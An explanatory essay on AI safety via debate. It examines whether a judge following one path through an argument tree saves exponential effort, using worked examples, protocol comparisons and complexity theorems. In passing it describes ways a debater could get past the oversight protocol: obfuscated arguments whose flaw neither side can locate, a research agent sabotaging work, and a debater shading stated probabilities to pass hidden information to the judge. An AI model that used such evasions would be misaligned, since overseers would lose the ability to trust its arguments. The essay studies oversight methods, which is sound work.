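# Does judging a single path through an AI debate save exponential effort?

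## The claim that one path can stand for the whole argument

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not settle alone. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who picks the winner. The verdict is a training signal, so over many debates the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that honesty would be the winning strategy.

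Much of debate's appeal is that it promises to save the judge work. The full justification for a hard answer may have more steps than anyone could read. Proponents say the judge can skip nearly all of them, because the debaters choose one line of argument and follow it to a single small claim, which is all the judge has to decide.

### Why the judge is weaker than the debaters

Developers already train AI systems on ratings of their output, which works as long as the rater can tell good output from bad. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists reasons why a person often can't. People have biases, they lack specialist knowledge (for example, to judge whether an injury was medical malpractice), and some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more computation than a person can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan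 and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety plans, gives the example of an AI system that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that such a contract does what the client wanted. If a second AI system points out a problem in a few lines, a person can check those lines quickly.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a messier case, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many small choices with several defensible options, and some unwritten requirements. For example, the agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to detect this practice from the finished paper.

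The judge can be an AI model instead of a human. A developer could use last year's model to judge this year's during training, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) regard this as a natural way for AI development to go in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. This setup nearly guarantees that the judge is weaker than the system it judges.

### How a debate runs

In the basic game of Irving and colleagues, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One debater's gain is the other's loss. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

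The running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One AI debater, Alice, says Alaska. The other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it believes no further statement would change the judge's mind.

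Two rules matter a good deal for what follows. First, the debate continues even when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure after hearing "Bali", and sure of the opposite after hearing about the passport. Second, a debater who changes the line of argument loses. If Alice had replied to "Bali" with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", Bob should win, since "Bali" was already a sufficient answer to "Alaska". Irving and colleagues are interested in debaters at the end of training, who already open with their best argument. The second rule would be odd in a conversation between people, who learn from each other while they argue.

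The exchange leaves out almost everything relevant to the choice. Irving and Askell draw a larger part of the same debate, with branches about jet lag, the length of the flight, the heat and the fact that it is January. The whole debate forms an *argument tree*, which consists of a claim, the *subclaims* that support it, the subclaims that support those, and so on. In Bob's argument, "Bali is the best choice" might rest on the subclaims that the traveller would enjoy it, can afford it and can get there in time. "Can get there in time" rests partly on the passport being ready, which rests on expedited service taking two weeks. The claim about expedited service is a *leaf*, a claim that the judge decides directly and nobody breaks down further. The line of claims from the original question to one leaf is a *path*. A tree's size depends on its *branching factor* (*q*), the number of subclaims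 under each claim, and its *depth* (*d*), the number of levels below the question. A tree with three subclaims under every claim and three levels has 27 leaves, and the debate reaches only one of them.

Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human participants at OpenAI, distinguished two kinds of tree in an interview on the podcast AXRP. The game tree contains every reply a debater could make at each point, while the argument tree contains the claims that support the top claim. The holiday debate is easiest to see as a game, but the claim about saving effort is easiest to examine in the argument tree.

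A mathematical example from Irving and colleagues has a much cleaner tree. Alice states how many primes there are up to a very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge only has to check the arithmetic along the way and whether that last number is prime.

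### What one path is evidence of

Irving and colleagues distinguish the *reason* for an answer from *evidence* about it. The reason is the entire tree of points and counterpoints that bear on the answer, which is too large to show to a person. But a single path through the tree is evidence about the result of the whole if sufficiently strong opponents choose it, so debates can be "unbranched" and therefore short. On this account, long arguments are long mostly because they cover many side arguments. An argument that is long because each step follows from the last can be rearranged so that a debater states the conclusion of the first half and the debate then goes into whichever half is in dispute.

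"AI Safety via Debate" compares judging a single path through a debate with watching a game of Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, so a novice shown a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, cannot assess it. But the novice can watch two copies of AlphaZero play on from that move until the game ends and the side with the higher score wins. One game between strong players is evidence about the opening move, just as an amateur can guess which of two professionals is better from watching them play once.

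Go is a good comparison, but the end of an argument may be harder to judge than the end of a Go game. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can score the final board without understanding why any stone is where it is.

In Barnes's account, a path is evidence because one debater has a tree in mind and the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If the searcher wants to win, knows how to search, and still ends at a leaf with nothing wrong with it, then the tree probably has no flawed leaf. The inference depends on the search. In a tree with a thousand leaves, one of them false, a leaf picked at random would look fine 999 times in 1,000, so the judge would learn almost nothing from seeing it. Barnes therefore adds that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opposing debater plays reasonably and raises the relevant criticisms. Irving and Askell attach a similar condition to the holiday debate, saying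 that the passport exchange is evidence about the unplayed debates only if the debaters are good at predicting which debates they would win.

### Who relies on it

Shah and colleagues repeat the claim almost unchanged in Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, writing that a human judge in a debate needs to assess only one path, although the tree of possible arguments around it is exponentially larger. They plan to focus more on debate than on any other method for helping people oversee stronger systems.

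The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has gone furthest in working out what a developer would have to show. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI research agent inside an AI company will not sabotage the research it does, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. In the training debates it describes, debaters typically follow a single "branch" for efficiency, and humans decide only the final sub-problem. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make the argument convincingly yet. The key assumptions they list include that the human input is good enough and that the protocol avoids obfuscated arguments, which are large arguments for a false conclusion in which neither debater can locate the flaw. They do not separately list the effort a person needs to understand the final sub-problem.

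In practice, debates often have no tree. In the training experiments of Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, one model solves a mathematics problem, a critic attacks the solution in at most 150 words, and the judge reads the whole exchange. Anthropic (2023) likewise described a debate programme without an explicit tree, in which the judge evaluates the entire argument. Such work can test whether criticism helps a weak judge, but it provides little evidence on whether one path can stand in for a tree that the judge never sees.

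### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument for judging a single path needs five premises.

1. The correct answer rests on steps that are each small enough for the judge to decide.
2. A false claim has a false subclaim under it, or else its subclaims do not support it.
3. The opposing debater can find that false subclaim or bad inference, and can steer the debate there.
4. The cost of understanding the leaf does not grow with the size of the tree.
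5. The judge decides the leaf correctly.

Suppose Alice gives a false answer. Something directly beneath it is wrong (premise 2), and Bob finds it and makes it the subject of the next round (premise 3). This repeats at each level until the debate reaches a false leaf or an inference that plainly fails. The judge sees the error (premise 5) and Alice loses. If Alice's answer is true and she can support it with true, checkable steps all the way down (premise 1), Bob has no error to find, because every path he might choose ends at a true leaf. The debate saves the judge effort only if the judge can assess the last claim without first reading much of the tree it came from (premise 4).

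Premise 2 is safe to accept. Li and colleagues build it into their definition of a valid breakdown, which requires that correct answers to the subclaims yield the correct answer to the claim above. In the simplest case, the claim is correct if all its subclaims are. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* likewise counts an argument as flawed if a leaf is bad or if some claim does not follow from the ones beneath it, which covers nearly every place an error could be.

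The other four could each fail, and the following sections examine them. Premise 1 also limits which questions the method covers. Barnes gave the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked on all the data the model was trained on. A judge could check that only by going back through the data. Shah and colleagues add that some reasons may be impossible to state succinctly in words. Irving and colleagues raise a related difficulty about judgements that weigh many separate pieces of evidence, since a debate explores only one. They propose that one debater summarise the evidence and the other be free to challenge any part of the summary. They think this works perfectly when the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but they are unsure about other cases.

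Proponents have worried most about premise 3. Irving and colleagues made a version of it their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show that a huge tree could be trusted by going through small parts of it, but their experiments with human debaters led them to doubt this.

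### What counts as the judge's effort

People who say that debate saves effort measure effort in different ways. One measure is the number of leaves the judge decides. Li and colleagues count *human-judgement queries*, which are questions put to the judge, modelled as an oracle that returns yes or no. Each query counts as one unit, whether a person would need three seconds or a week to answer it.

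Another measure of effort is how much the judge reads. Under the original rules, the judge sees the question, both answers and every statement, so the reading grows with the length of the path even when there is only one leaf to decide. In the version Buhl and colleagues describe, the human decides only the final sub-problem, and so reads only that claim and whatever else is needed to understand it.

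Time is yet another measure, since a lemma from an unfamiliar branch of mathematics could take a judge all afternoon even if it is no longer than "Expedited service takes two weeks." *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that human time is typically among the most expensive resources in oversight, but it measures the number of bits a verifier must inspect to decide the debate correctly. Its definition sets no limit on the length of the transcript, which may be far longer than the part the verifier inspects.

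Their verifier is an algorithm with a fixed rule for interpreting the bits it looks up. But a person ruling on one disputed clause on page 2,000 of a contract may first have to find out what its terms mean. A count of leaves or bits would not include that reading or the time it takes.

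## How large the saving is, and compared with what

An argument tree with branching factor *q* and depth *d* has *q^d* leaves, because each level has *q* times as many claims as the one above it. Li and colleagues use the same figure for the number of human-judgement queries in a brute-force debate, where the judge answers one for every leaf.

A judge who follows one path reads far less. At each level Alice lists the *q* subclaims under the disputed claim. The judge reads all of them, because they have to support the claim above as a group, and then Bob picks the one he thinks is false. The judge ends up reading the original claim plus *q* claims per level, which is 1 + *qd*. With three subclaims under every claim, this comes to:

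| Depth | Leaves | Claims in the whole tree | Claims read on one path | Whole tree ÷ path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 7 | about 2 |
| 6 | 729 | 1,093 | 19 | about 58 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 797,161 | 37 | about 21,500 |

Each extra level triples the tree but adds only three claims to the judge's reading, so the saving grows exponentially with depth. The length of the path grows with the logarithm of the tree's size. The saving is small for shallow trees. At depth 2, the judge reads 7 of the 13 claims, and reading the other six would take little extra effort.

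Sometimes each debater defends their own argument, and the debate may have to follow a path down each argument's tree. Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, notes that this only doubles the work. At depth 12, the judge would read 74 of the about 1.6 million claims in the two trees.

The formula also assumes that a debater loses if one of their claims turns out to be false. Irving and colleagues point out that in competitive debating, speakers instead lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered. A judge who applied that rule would make Bob answer all three subclaims at every level, so the debate would cover the whole tree. They also suspect that judges may find the single-flaw rule unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still want to side with Bob.

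The saving depends on the tree's width as well as its depth. A tree with a million leaves could have ten subclaims per claim and six levels, in which case the judge reads 61 claims, or 1,000 subclaims per claim and two levels, in which case the judge reads 2,001. But nobody has to list the subclaims if a rule specifies them. If Alice claims that Alaska is the best of 1,000 destinations, she is implicitly claiming that it is better than each of the other 999. Bob can answer that Bali is better, and the judge then compares only those two. Irving and colleagues use this case to argue that even a debate of depth two can be powerful, provided that the judge can compare any two destinations.

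### Counting primes by halves

The prime-counting debate is small enough to work through by hand. The numbers from 0 to 15 include six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven.

| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
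| 3 | 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count above, and then tests whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses, and the judge has tested one number instead of sixteen.

The judge never finds out whether there are four primes between 0 and 7. The judge accepts the count of four because Bob did not dispute it.

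There are 82,025 primes below 2^20 (1,048,576), according to *Number of primes <= 2^n*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. If Alice claims there are 82,026, the debate takes 20 rounds. The judge reads 41 counts, does 20 additions and tests one number for primality. Doubling the range would add one round.

Bob has a much harder job. To pick the false half in the first round, he has to know how many primes there are in a range of half a million numbers. The debate has moved the counting from the judge to the debaters, and it may not have reduced the total work. Li and colleagues mention a protocol that needs only one query to the judge, but its running time still grows as *q^d*, which they call infeasible in most cases.

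### Turning a sequence into a tree

Ranges of numbers split naturally into halves, but many arguments look more like a chain, in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose a company made 1,024 transactions in a year, and Alice and Bob disagree about the closing balance. Alice states the balance after transaction 512. If that figure is right, her mistake is in the second half of the transactions; otherwise it is in the first. Bob picks the half with the mistake, Alice states the balance at its midpoint, and they repeat this until they are arguing about one transaction. Halving turns the chain of 1,024 steps into a tree ten levels deep, so this takes ten rounds.

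This works because the balance contains everything that the second half of the year needs from the first. The midpoint of a long proof would have to include every lemma that the later steps use, and the midpoint of a weather simulation would have to include the state of the whole atmosphere. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) show in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that if a computation has *T* steps and needs a memory of size *S*, the judge's time grows as *S* log *T*. A large *S* can therefore mean a lot of work for the judge even when there are only a few rounds.

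The debaters' time grows as *T* log *T*, so they do at least as much work as the original computation. They must be able to state the correct midpoint of any disputed stretch, even if they found the answer another way. In the 2018 version of debate, *T* could be exponentially large, and the honest debater would have had to simulate the whole computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a serious limit, and their own protocols keep the honest debater's work polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

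Random steps cause a separate problem. In a simulation where every step includes random noise, Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final result is wildly improbable, and Bob has no single bad step to point to. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their halving protocol fails here, although the 2023 paper has a protocol for some such cases. Statistics are also awkward to debate. For the average of a million survey responses, the debaters need about 20 rounds and must name each subset of respondents in a way the judge can follow.

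Engineers already settle disputes over exact computations this way. *Verde* (2025) describes a system for clients who pay several providers to train or run a neural network and get different results. A referee compares the providers' records of intermediate states and narrows the dispute to the first operation on which they differ. *BitVMX* (2024) describes a design for checking computations on Bitcoin, in which splitting the computation more ways at each round reduces the number of rounds but requires more data in each. Finding the first disputed step out of 2^32 (about four billion) takes 32 rounds with two-way splits, 16 with four-way splits and 8 with sixteen-way splits.

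*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes the same lopsided split of work as in debate, with the honest party's work growing with the full length of the computation and the work on the referee's side growing with its logarithm. These systems also avoid the problem of large midpoints, because the referee compares short fingerprints (hashes) of the states instead of the states themselves. They are decent evidence that halving works when every step has an exact answer that a machine can check, but few of the arguments that debate's proponents care about have such steps.

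### Compared with what

All the savings so far are relative to reading the whole tree, and in that comparison they are exponential. But hardly anyone would have read the whole tree. Suppose a judge has time to read 100 claims, and each claim has three subclaims. Reading everything, the judge could finish a tree of depth 3, which has 27 leaves. Following one path, the judge could reach the bottom of a tree of depth 33, which has more than five quadrillion leaves. The judge spends the same amount of time in both cases, but the debate can settle questions that would otherwise have taken too long to judge. It would therefore be a mistake to count a minute for each of the five quadrillion leaves as time saved.

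A more demanding comparison is with spot checks, where the judge skips the debate and checks some leaves at random. How well this works depends on how common errors are. Suppose the tree of depth 12 has exactly one false leaf, and that this is enough to make the argument fail. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check about 505,000 of the 531,441 leaves. If Bob knows where it is, he can reach it in 12 moves. The advantage over random checking is then exponential in the depth. But if a quarter of the leaves are false, 11 random checks will find one about 96% of the time, however large the tree is, so the debate offers little advantage.

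Li and colleagues give an example in which both situations arise from the same question. Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a topic support some statistical assumption. If she says that 66 of them do, and the true number is below 50, then at least 17 of her 66 don't support it. Ten papers drawn at random from the 66 will include at least one of those about 96% of the time. If she says that 50 do, a single paper that doesn't would overturn the majority, and ten random papers would include it only 20% of the time, so someone has to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

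Barnes and Christiano concluded from their experiments that people may be able to trust an argument only if, were it wrong, a random search would turn up a flaw. A random search would do so if the argument is small, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. If they are right, debate loses its exponential advantage over spot checks, because that advantage exists only when errors are rare and Bob knows where they are. If Bob doesn't know, the judge may need a great many debates to find one.

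Rewriting an argument to make rare errors common doesn't help much here. The PCP theorem, a result in computer science, shows how to rewrite a proof so that a checker who reads three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of noticing a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that this requires a precise mathematical definition of a correct answer. The theorem no longer holds when the steps depend on a black box, such as a human's opinion about whether a study has a clear methodological flaw.

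Some questions are hard to answer but have short proofs. For example, 2,047 is not prime because it equals 23 × 89. Anyone can check this with one multiplication, so a debate would save nothing. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. Irving and colleagues make their theoretical case for debate with PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, a good deal more. One of their examples is counting the primes below a very large number. No one knows of a short proof of the total.

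To get beyond short proofs, the judge has to accept claims that nobody has proved. In the prime debate, the judge accepted that there are four primes between 0 and 7 because Bob didn't dispute it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* objects that this requires the judge to treat claims about huge computations as true until someone disputes them, and to assume that at least one debater is honest. The essay argues that if the judge instead weighs every claim on its merits, debate only gets as far as NP. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of debates between people, accepts a similar limit. In the worst case, its judges can decide only when one side has given positive proof, and the study concedes that this gives up some of the power of the 2018 proposal. Such caution is sensible, but it loses the exponential saving.

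Some arguments fall in between, because someone has written them out in full but they take very long to read. Imagine a contract with 50,000 sentences. A debate could get down to one sentence in 16 rounds of halving, or Bob could point at it. Either would save the judge a great deal of reading, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the contract's length. But a contract that is twice as long takes only about twice as long to read, whereas adding one binary digit to the limit in the prime-counting question doubles the number of candidates. The work avoided is exponential in the size of the question only if the depth of the tree grows roughly in proportion to that size. Li and colleagues describe the standard theoretical setting as one where depth grows with the logarithm of the size, and there their own protocol is polynomially faster than visiting every leaf.

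Having a judge follow a single path may not be the most efficient way to check a written argument either. Barnes and Christiano say that with enough computing power to check every step, the debaters can write out their entire proofs and a model trained to imitate a human can look for flaws. The saving from debate then has to be measured against a human reading only the sentences the model flags, which could be a few dozen of the 50,000.

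Finally, the judge could try to answer the question alone. This is the obvious choice for the primes below 2^20, which an ordinary laptop can count in well under a second, but not for the primes below 2^100, where the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^50 steps, or about a quadrillion. That is far better than testing 2^100 numbers one at a time, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of digits. A debate would take 100 rounds, so the judge's saving is exponential even compared with this method, although the debaters would still have to find the counts somehow.

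Most questions that people ask don't have a best known algorithm to compare a debate with. A traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali thinks for ten minutes, relies on a few impressions, and gets it right some of the time. They don't search a tree of arguments, so we can't measure what a debate saves them by counting the tree's leaves, or call the saving "exponential". If they would also spend ten minutes on the debate, it saves no time, and its value depends on how much more often it leads them to the better holiday.

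## What the theorems about debate count as the judge's cost

In the theory of debate, researchers replace the human judge with an algorithm so that they can prove how much work the judge has to do. They have measured that work in running time, bits read and questions put to a human. The same debate can require very little work by one of these measures and a lot by another.

### Debate and PSPACE

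PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. One example from Irving and colleagues is deciding who wins a game of Go under perfect play, with a cap on the number of turns. A computer can try every possible game one after another. It only needs to keep track of the current game, but trying them all would take far longer than the age of the universe.

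"AI safety via debate" (2018) proved that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. For each problem, there is a judge whose running time is polynomial in the question's length, and two perfect debaters will lead that judge to the right answer in a polynomial number of statements.

The proof uses the textbook fact that every PSPACE question amounts to asking who wins a certain game. Alice makes a move, Bob replies, and so on for a polynomial number of turns, and then a quick test decides the winner. Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. The debate is this game, and the judge applies the test.

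Halving a long computation, as with the company's 1,024 transactions, shows why such a game always exists. A computer with 1,000 bits of memory has at most 2^1000 states, so it either finishes within 2^1000 steps or loops forever. If Alice and Bob argue about what is in memory at each midpoint, 1,000 rounds of halving narrow the dispute to one step. The judge reads about 1,000 memory states of 1,000 bits each, or a million bits, to settle a computation that nobody could ever run. Debate can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by trying every possible debate one after another, as in the Go example.

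A polynomial limit on the judge's time can still allow more work than a person could practically do. For a question of 1,000 words, a judge who needs *n*² seconds to judge *n* words would take more than 11 days, and one who needs *n*³ seconds would take almost 32 years. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only". They take the theorem to suggest that, above some threshold of judging ability, the main limit on debate is how capable the debaters are, but they leave open whether people are above that threshold.

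### Counting the bits the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits the judge reads. The question has an input of *n* bits and an answer of 0 or 1. One debater argues for 0 and the other for 1, and they take turns writing bits for a number of rounds fixed in advance. The judge then looks up bits one at a time, from the input or from the debate, and can choose each one based on those already read. The debate is valid if the debater on the correct side can always force the right verdict. The *Debate Query Complexity* of the question is the smallest number of lookups that is enough for a valid debate. Neither the length of the debate nor the judge's thinking between lookups counts towards it.

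Their first result is about single-path debates over questions that a *circuit* can answer. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. The debaters start at the final gate and work backwards, choosing at each move which of a gate's two inputs to follow, until they reach a bit of the original question. The judge reads the path and that bit, so it reads at most one bit more than the circuit's depth.

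In the second protocol, which doesn't use a path, Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit. Bob then gives the address of one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, and the judge checks only that gate.

For example, a circuit with three gates computes "(*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND *d*)" on the inputs 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first AND gate gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the OR gate gives 1. Alice is arguing that the answer is 0, so she has to write a wrong value somewhere. Suppose she writes 0 for the second AND gate. Bob points to that gate, and the judge looks up Alice's 0 and the gate's two inputs, which are both 1. An AND gate with two 1s gives 1, so Alice loses.

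If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits for Bob's address, one bit for Alice's value and two for the inputs, for a total of log₂ *s* + 3. This is five bits in the tiny circuit, one more than the whole input, but the saving is very large in large circuits. For a circuit with *n* = 1,000,000 input bits, *n*² gates and depth *n*, the judge would need to read up to 1,000,001 bits in the first protocol and only 43 in the second. The judge also reads none of the claims between the final answer and the disputed gate.

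No debate can do much better than this. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits can look in at most 2^*ℓ* different places across all possible debates. If each of the *n* input bits can affect the answer, the judge must be able to look at each of them, so *ℓ* must be at least log₂ *n*, which is about 20 for a million bits of input. If the judge may choose at random where to look and be wrong at most a third of the time, this minimum falls by at most three bits.

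Their main theorem connects the bit count to the 2018 result. The questions that debate can settle with a number of bits proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial-length string of extra information that is the same for all questions of a given length.

To prove that logarithmically many bits are enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from the ordinary debate for a PSPACE question. The judge in that debate runs in polynomial time, so the judge's reasoning can be written as a circuit with polynomially many gates. Alice writes the value of every gate in the judge's circuit, Bob points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. For the other direction, they note that a judge who reads so few bits can only ever look in polynomially many places. The debaters can therefore leave out every round the judge could never look at, and the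 judge's lookup rule fits on the cheat sheet.

### About 20 bits for a million-bit question

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits, roughly 20,000 words of plain text, requires only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is the logarithm of a million, which is the *minimum* for any question that depends on its whole input. The number of bits that their proof guarantees to be enough is higher, and it depends on the size of the circuit:

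| Gates in the circuit, for *n* = 1,000,000 | Bits that are enough for the judge | Values Alice writes |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 23 | 1 million |
| *n*² | 43 | 1 trillion |
| *n*³ | 63 | 1 quintillion (10^18) |

A judge whose reasoning takes a circuit of *n*³ gates would therefore read up to 63 bits. The true minimum may be lower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a proof that the judge must read even log₂ *n* + 6 bits (26 here) for some problem in NP would also prove that the problem needs circuits of at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound they knew of was about 5*n* gates. So the figure of 20 might be about right for many problems, but their theorem doesn't establish it.

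The difference between 20 bits and 63 hardly matters for the judge, since 63 bits is about eight characters of text. Circuit size matters much more for Alice. At a million values per second, she would need about 12 days to write out the circuit with *n*² gates and almost 32,000 years for the one with *n*³. Bob then has to find her mistake.

### Counting questions put to a person

Alice can write out the judge's reasoning gate by gate only if she knows the circuit. Nobody has a circuit for a person's opinion on whether a study is badly designed. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat human judgement as an oracle that answers yes or no.

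In these theorems, the judge consists of an algorithm that follows the debate and does the bookkeeping, and a person who answers the questions the algorithm passes on. The theorems count three quantities separately: the debaters' running time, the algorithm's running time, and the number of questions put to the person. A debate is "doubly efficient" if the debaters run in polynomial time and both of the judge's costs are much smaller than the debaters' running time.

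Suppose first that people always give the same answer to the same question. A task takes *T* steps, some mechanical and some requiring human judgement. In the version with cross-examination, which lets the judge read only selected parts of the debate, Alice writes out all *T* steps and Bob points to one he thinks is wrong. The algorithm checks that step if it is mechanical, and otherwise a person answers one question. The number of human queries therefore does not depend on *T*. The algorithm's time grows as *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of a question to the human. The judge also avoids reading whole memory states, which halving requires.

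This result covers tasks for which a person could, with enough patience, have checked every step of the written argument. These are a narrower class than PSPACE, whose computations can be exponentially long. The debaters must also be able to predict how a person would answer each question, since they can't ask one at every step. The method saves human time during training. Afterwards, the models still debate, but nobody consults a human, and Alice's answer stands unless Bob objects. Irving and colleagues suggested saving more human time by training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts, so that people would only need to judge some of the debates.

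### When people give different answers

People often disagree, and the same person may answer differently on another day, so in the second part of the 2023 paper the oracle answers "yes" to a question with some probability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, Alice states how likely a human rater is to see such a flaw. Suppose she says 75% for one study and Bob objects. The judge then asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

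Undisputed steps still need definite answers, and Alice must not be free to choose convenient ones. She and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine the answer, which is yes with the probability Alice stated. If either of them picks at random, the other can't steer the result.

The cost depends on a number *K*, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's judgements. If the probability of a yes shifts by up to one percentage point in every judgement, the probability that the final answer is yes shifts by less than *K* points. The larger *K* is, the more precisely the judge has to measure the disputed probability. The number of queries grows as *K*², for the same reason that pollsters need four times as many answers to halve their margin of error.

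Suppose a review asks about 10,000 studies and reports the majority verdict. If 90% of raters agree about each study, only a large shift in opinion could change the result, and *K* is about 2.4. If raters are split almost evenly on each study, shifting every judgement by a tenth of a percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by about eight percentage points, so *K* is about 80. *K*² is then about 6,400, not far below the 10,000 judgements that the debate was supposed to avoid. *K* has to be well below the square root of *T* for the protocol to save anything.

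The number of queries is "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the task, and it can still be large. The paper's description of the protocol puts the number of samples at 192*d*² log 100, with *d* = 150*K*. Even with *K* = 1, that is about 20 million questions for one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers to trust the different constants in their computer-checked proof instead, and proofs of this kind usually leave a lot of slack. Still, in the paper's description, the judge tests whether Alice's figure is within a sixth of a percentage point, and an ordinary poll with that margin of error could require up to 350,000 answers.

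*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that the margin also lets Alice shade her probabilities, by amounts too small to lose her the debate, to convey information about an unrelated matter. The total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if each round reveals very little. The verdict can therefore be correct while the transcript influences the judge in ways that nobody has checked. The paper proposes that Bob also look for small discrepancies that persist across rounds, which adds to the judge's work.

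*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) argues that an answer that depends on a few doubtful judgements may not be worth much anyway. It studies tasks whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements change. These tasks don't need a second debater, because one AI system commits to all the judgements it relied on and the judge spot-checks them. In the most efficient protocol, the number of queries is proportional to one divided by that fraction, so it would be in the hundreds if the result can withstand changes to 1% of the judgements. The caffeine review would qualify if raters mostly agreed, but not if they were evenly split.

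### When the judge makes a mistake

In the 2023 paper, the oracle's answers define what is correct. If 75% of raters see a flaw in a sound study, Alice's correct answer is 75%. The premise that the judge decides the leaf correctly is therefore true by definition.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) instead assume that claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks, and that a person may carry out a check incorrectly. One AI system defends a claim, with no second debater. The person checks parts of the claim, rejecting it as soon as a check fails and accepting it after enough have passed.

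Their analysis combines two probabilities. A false claim passes a properly done check with probability at most *q*, because the person may look in the wrong place. The person does the check properly with probability at least *c*. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The person keeps checking until the product of these bounds over all the checks is below a chosen limit, such as 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim then has at most a 5% chance of acceptance, however cleverly the AI system answers. But each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake.

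In one example, a conference schedule has ten sessions and 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once. The organiser repeatedly picks a requirement at random and checks it correctly 90% of the time. If the schedule has one conflict, each check has a 0.9% chance of exposing it, so the organiser needs 332 passed checks, more than three times the number of requirements, to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%. The chance of doing 332 checks without a mistake is less than one in a quadrillion, so the organiser would almost certainly reject a schedule that meets every requirement.

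A second debater, Bob, would help a lot here by pointing to the speaker with two overlapping sessions. The organiser would then make one check and get it right 90% of the time, but the whole verdict would depend on that check. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, three judges would be right about 97% of the time and five about 99%. A vote wouldn't help if the step itself is confusing and the judges all make the same mistake.

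Mistakes also add up along a path. A judge who checks the inference at every level of a depth-12 tree and then the leaf makes 13 checks. If each check is right 99% of the time, all 13 are right 88% of the time. At 90% per check, this falls to 25%. Ruling only on the step that Bob disputes, as in the protocols where Alice writes everything out, is therefore safer.

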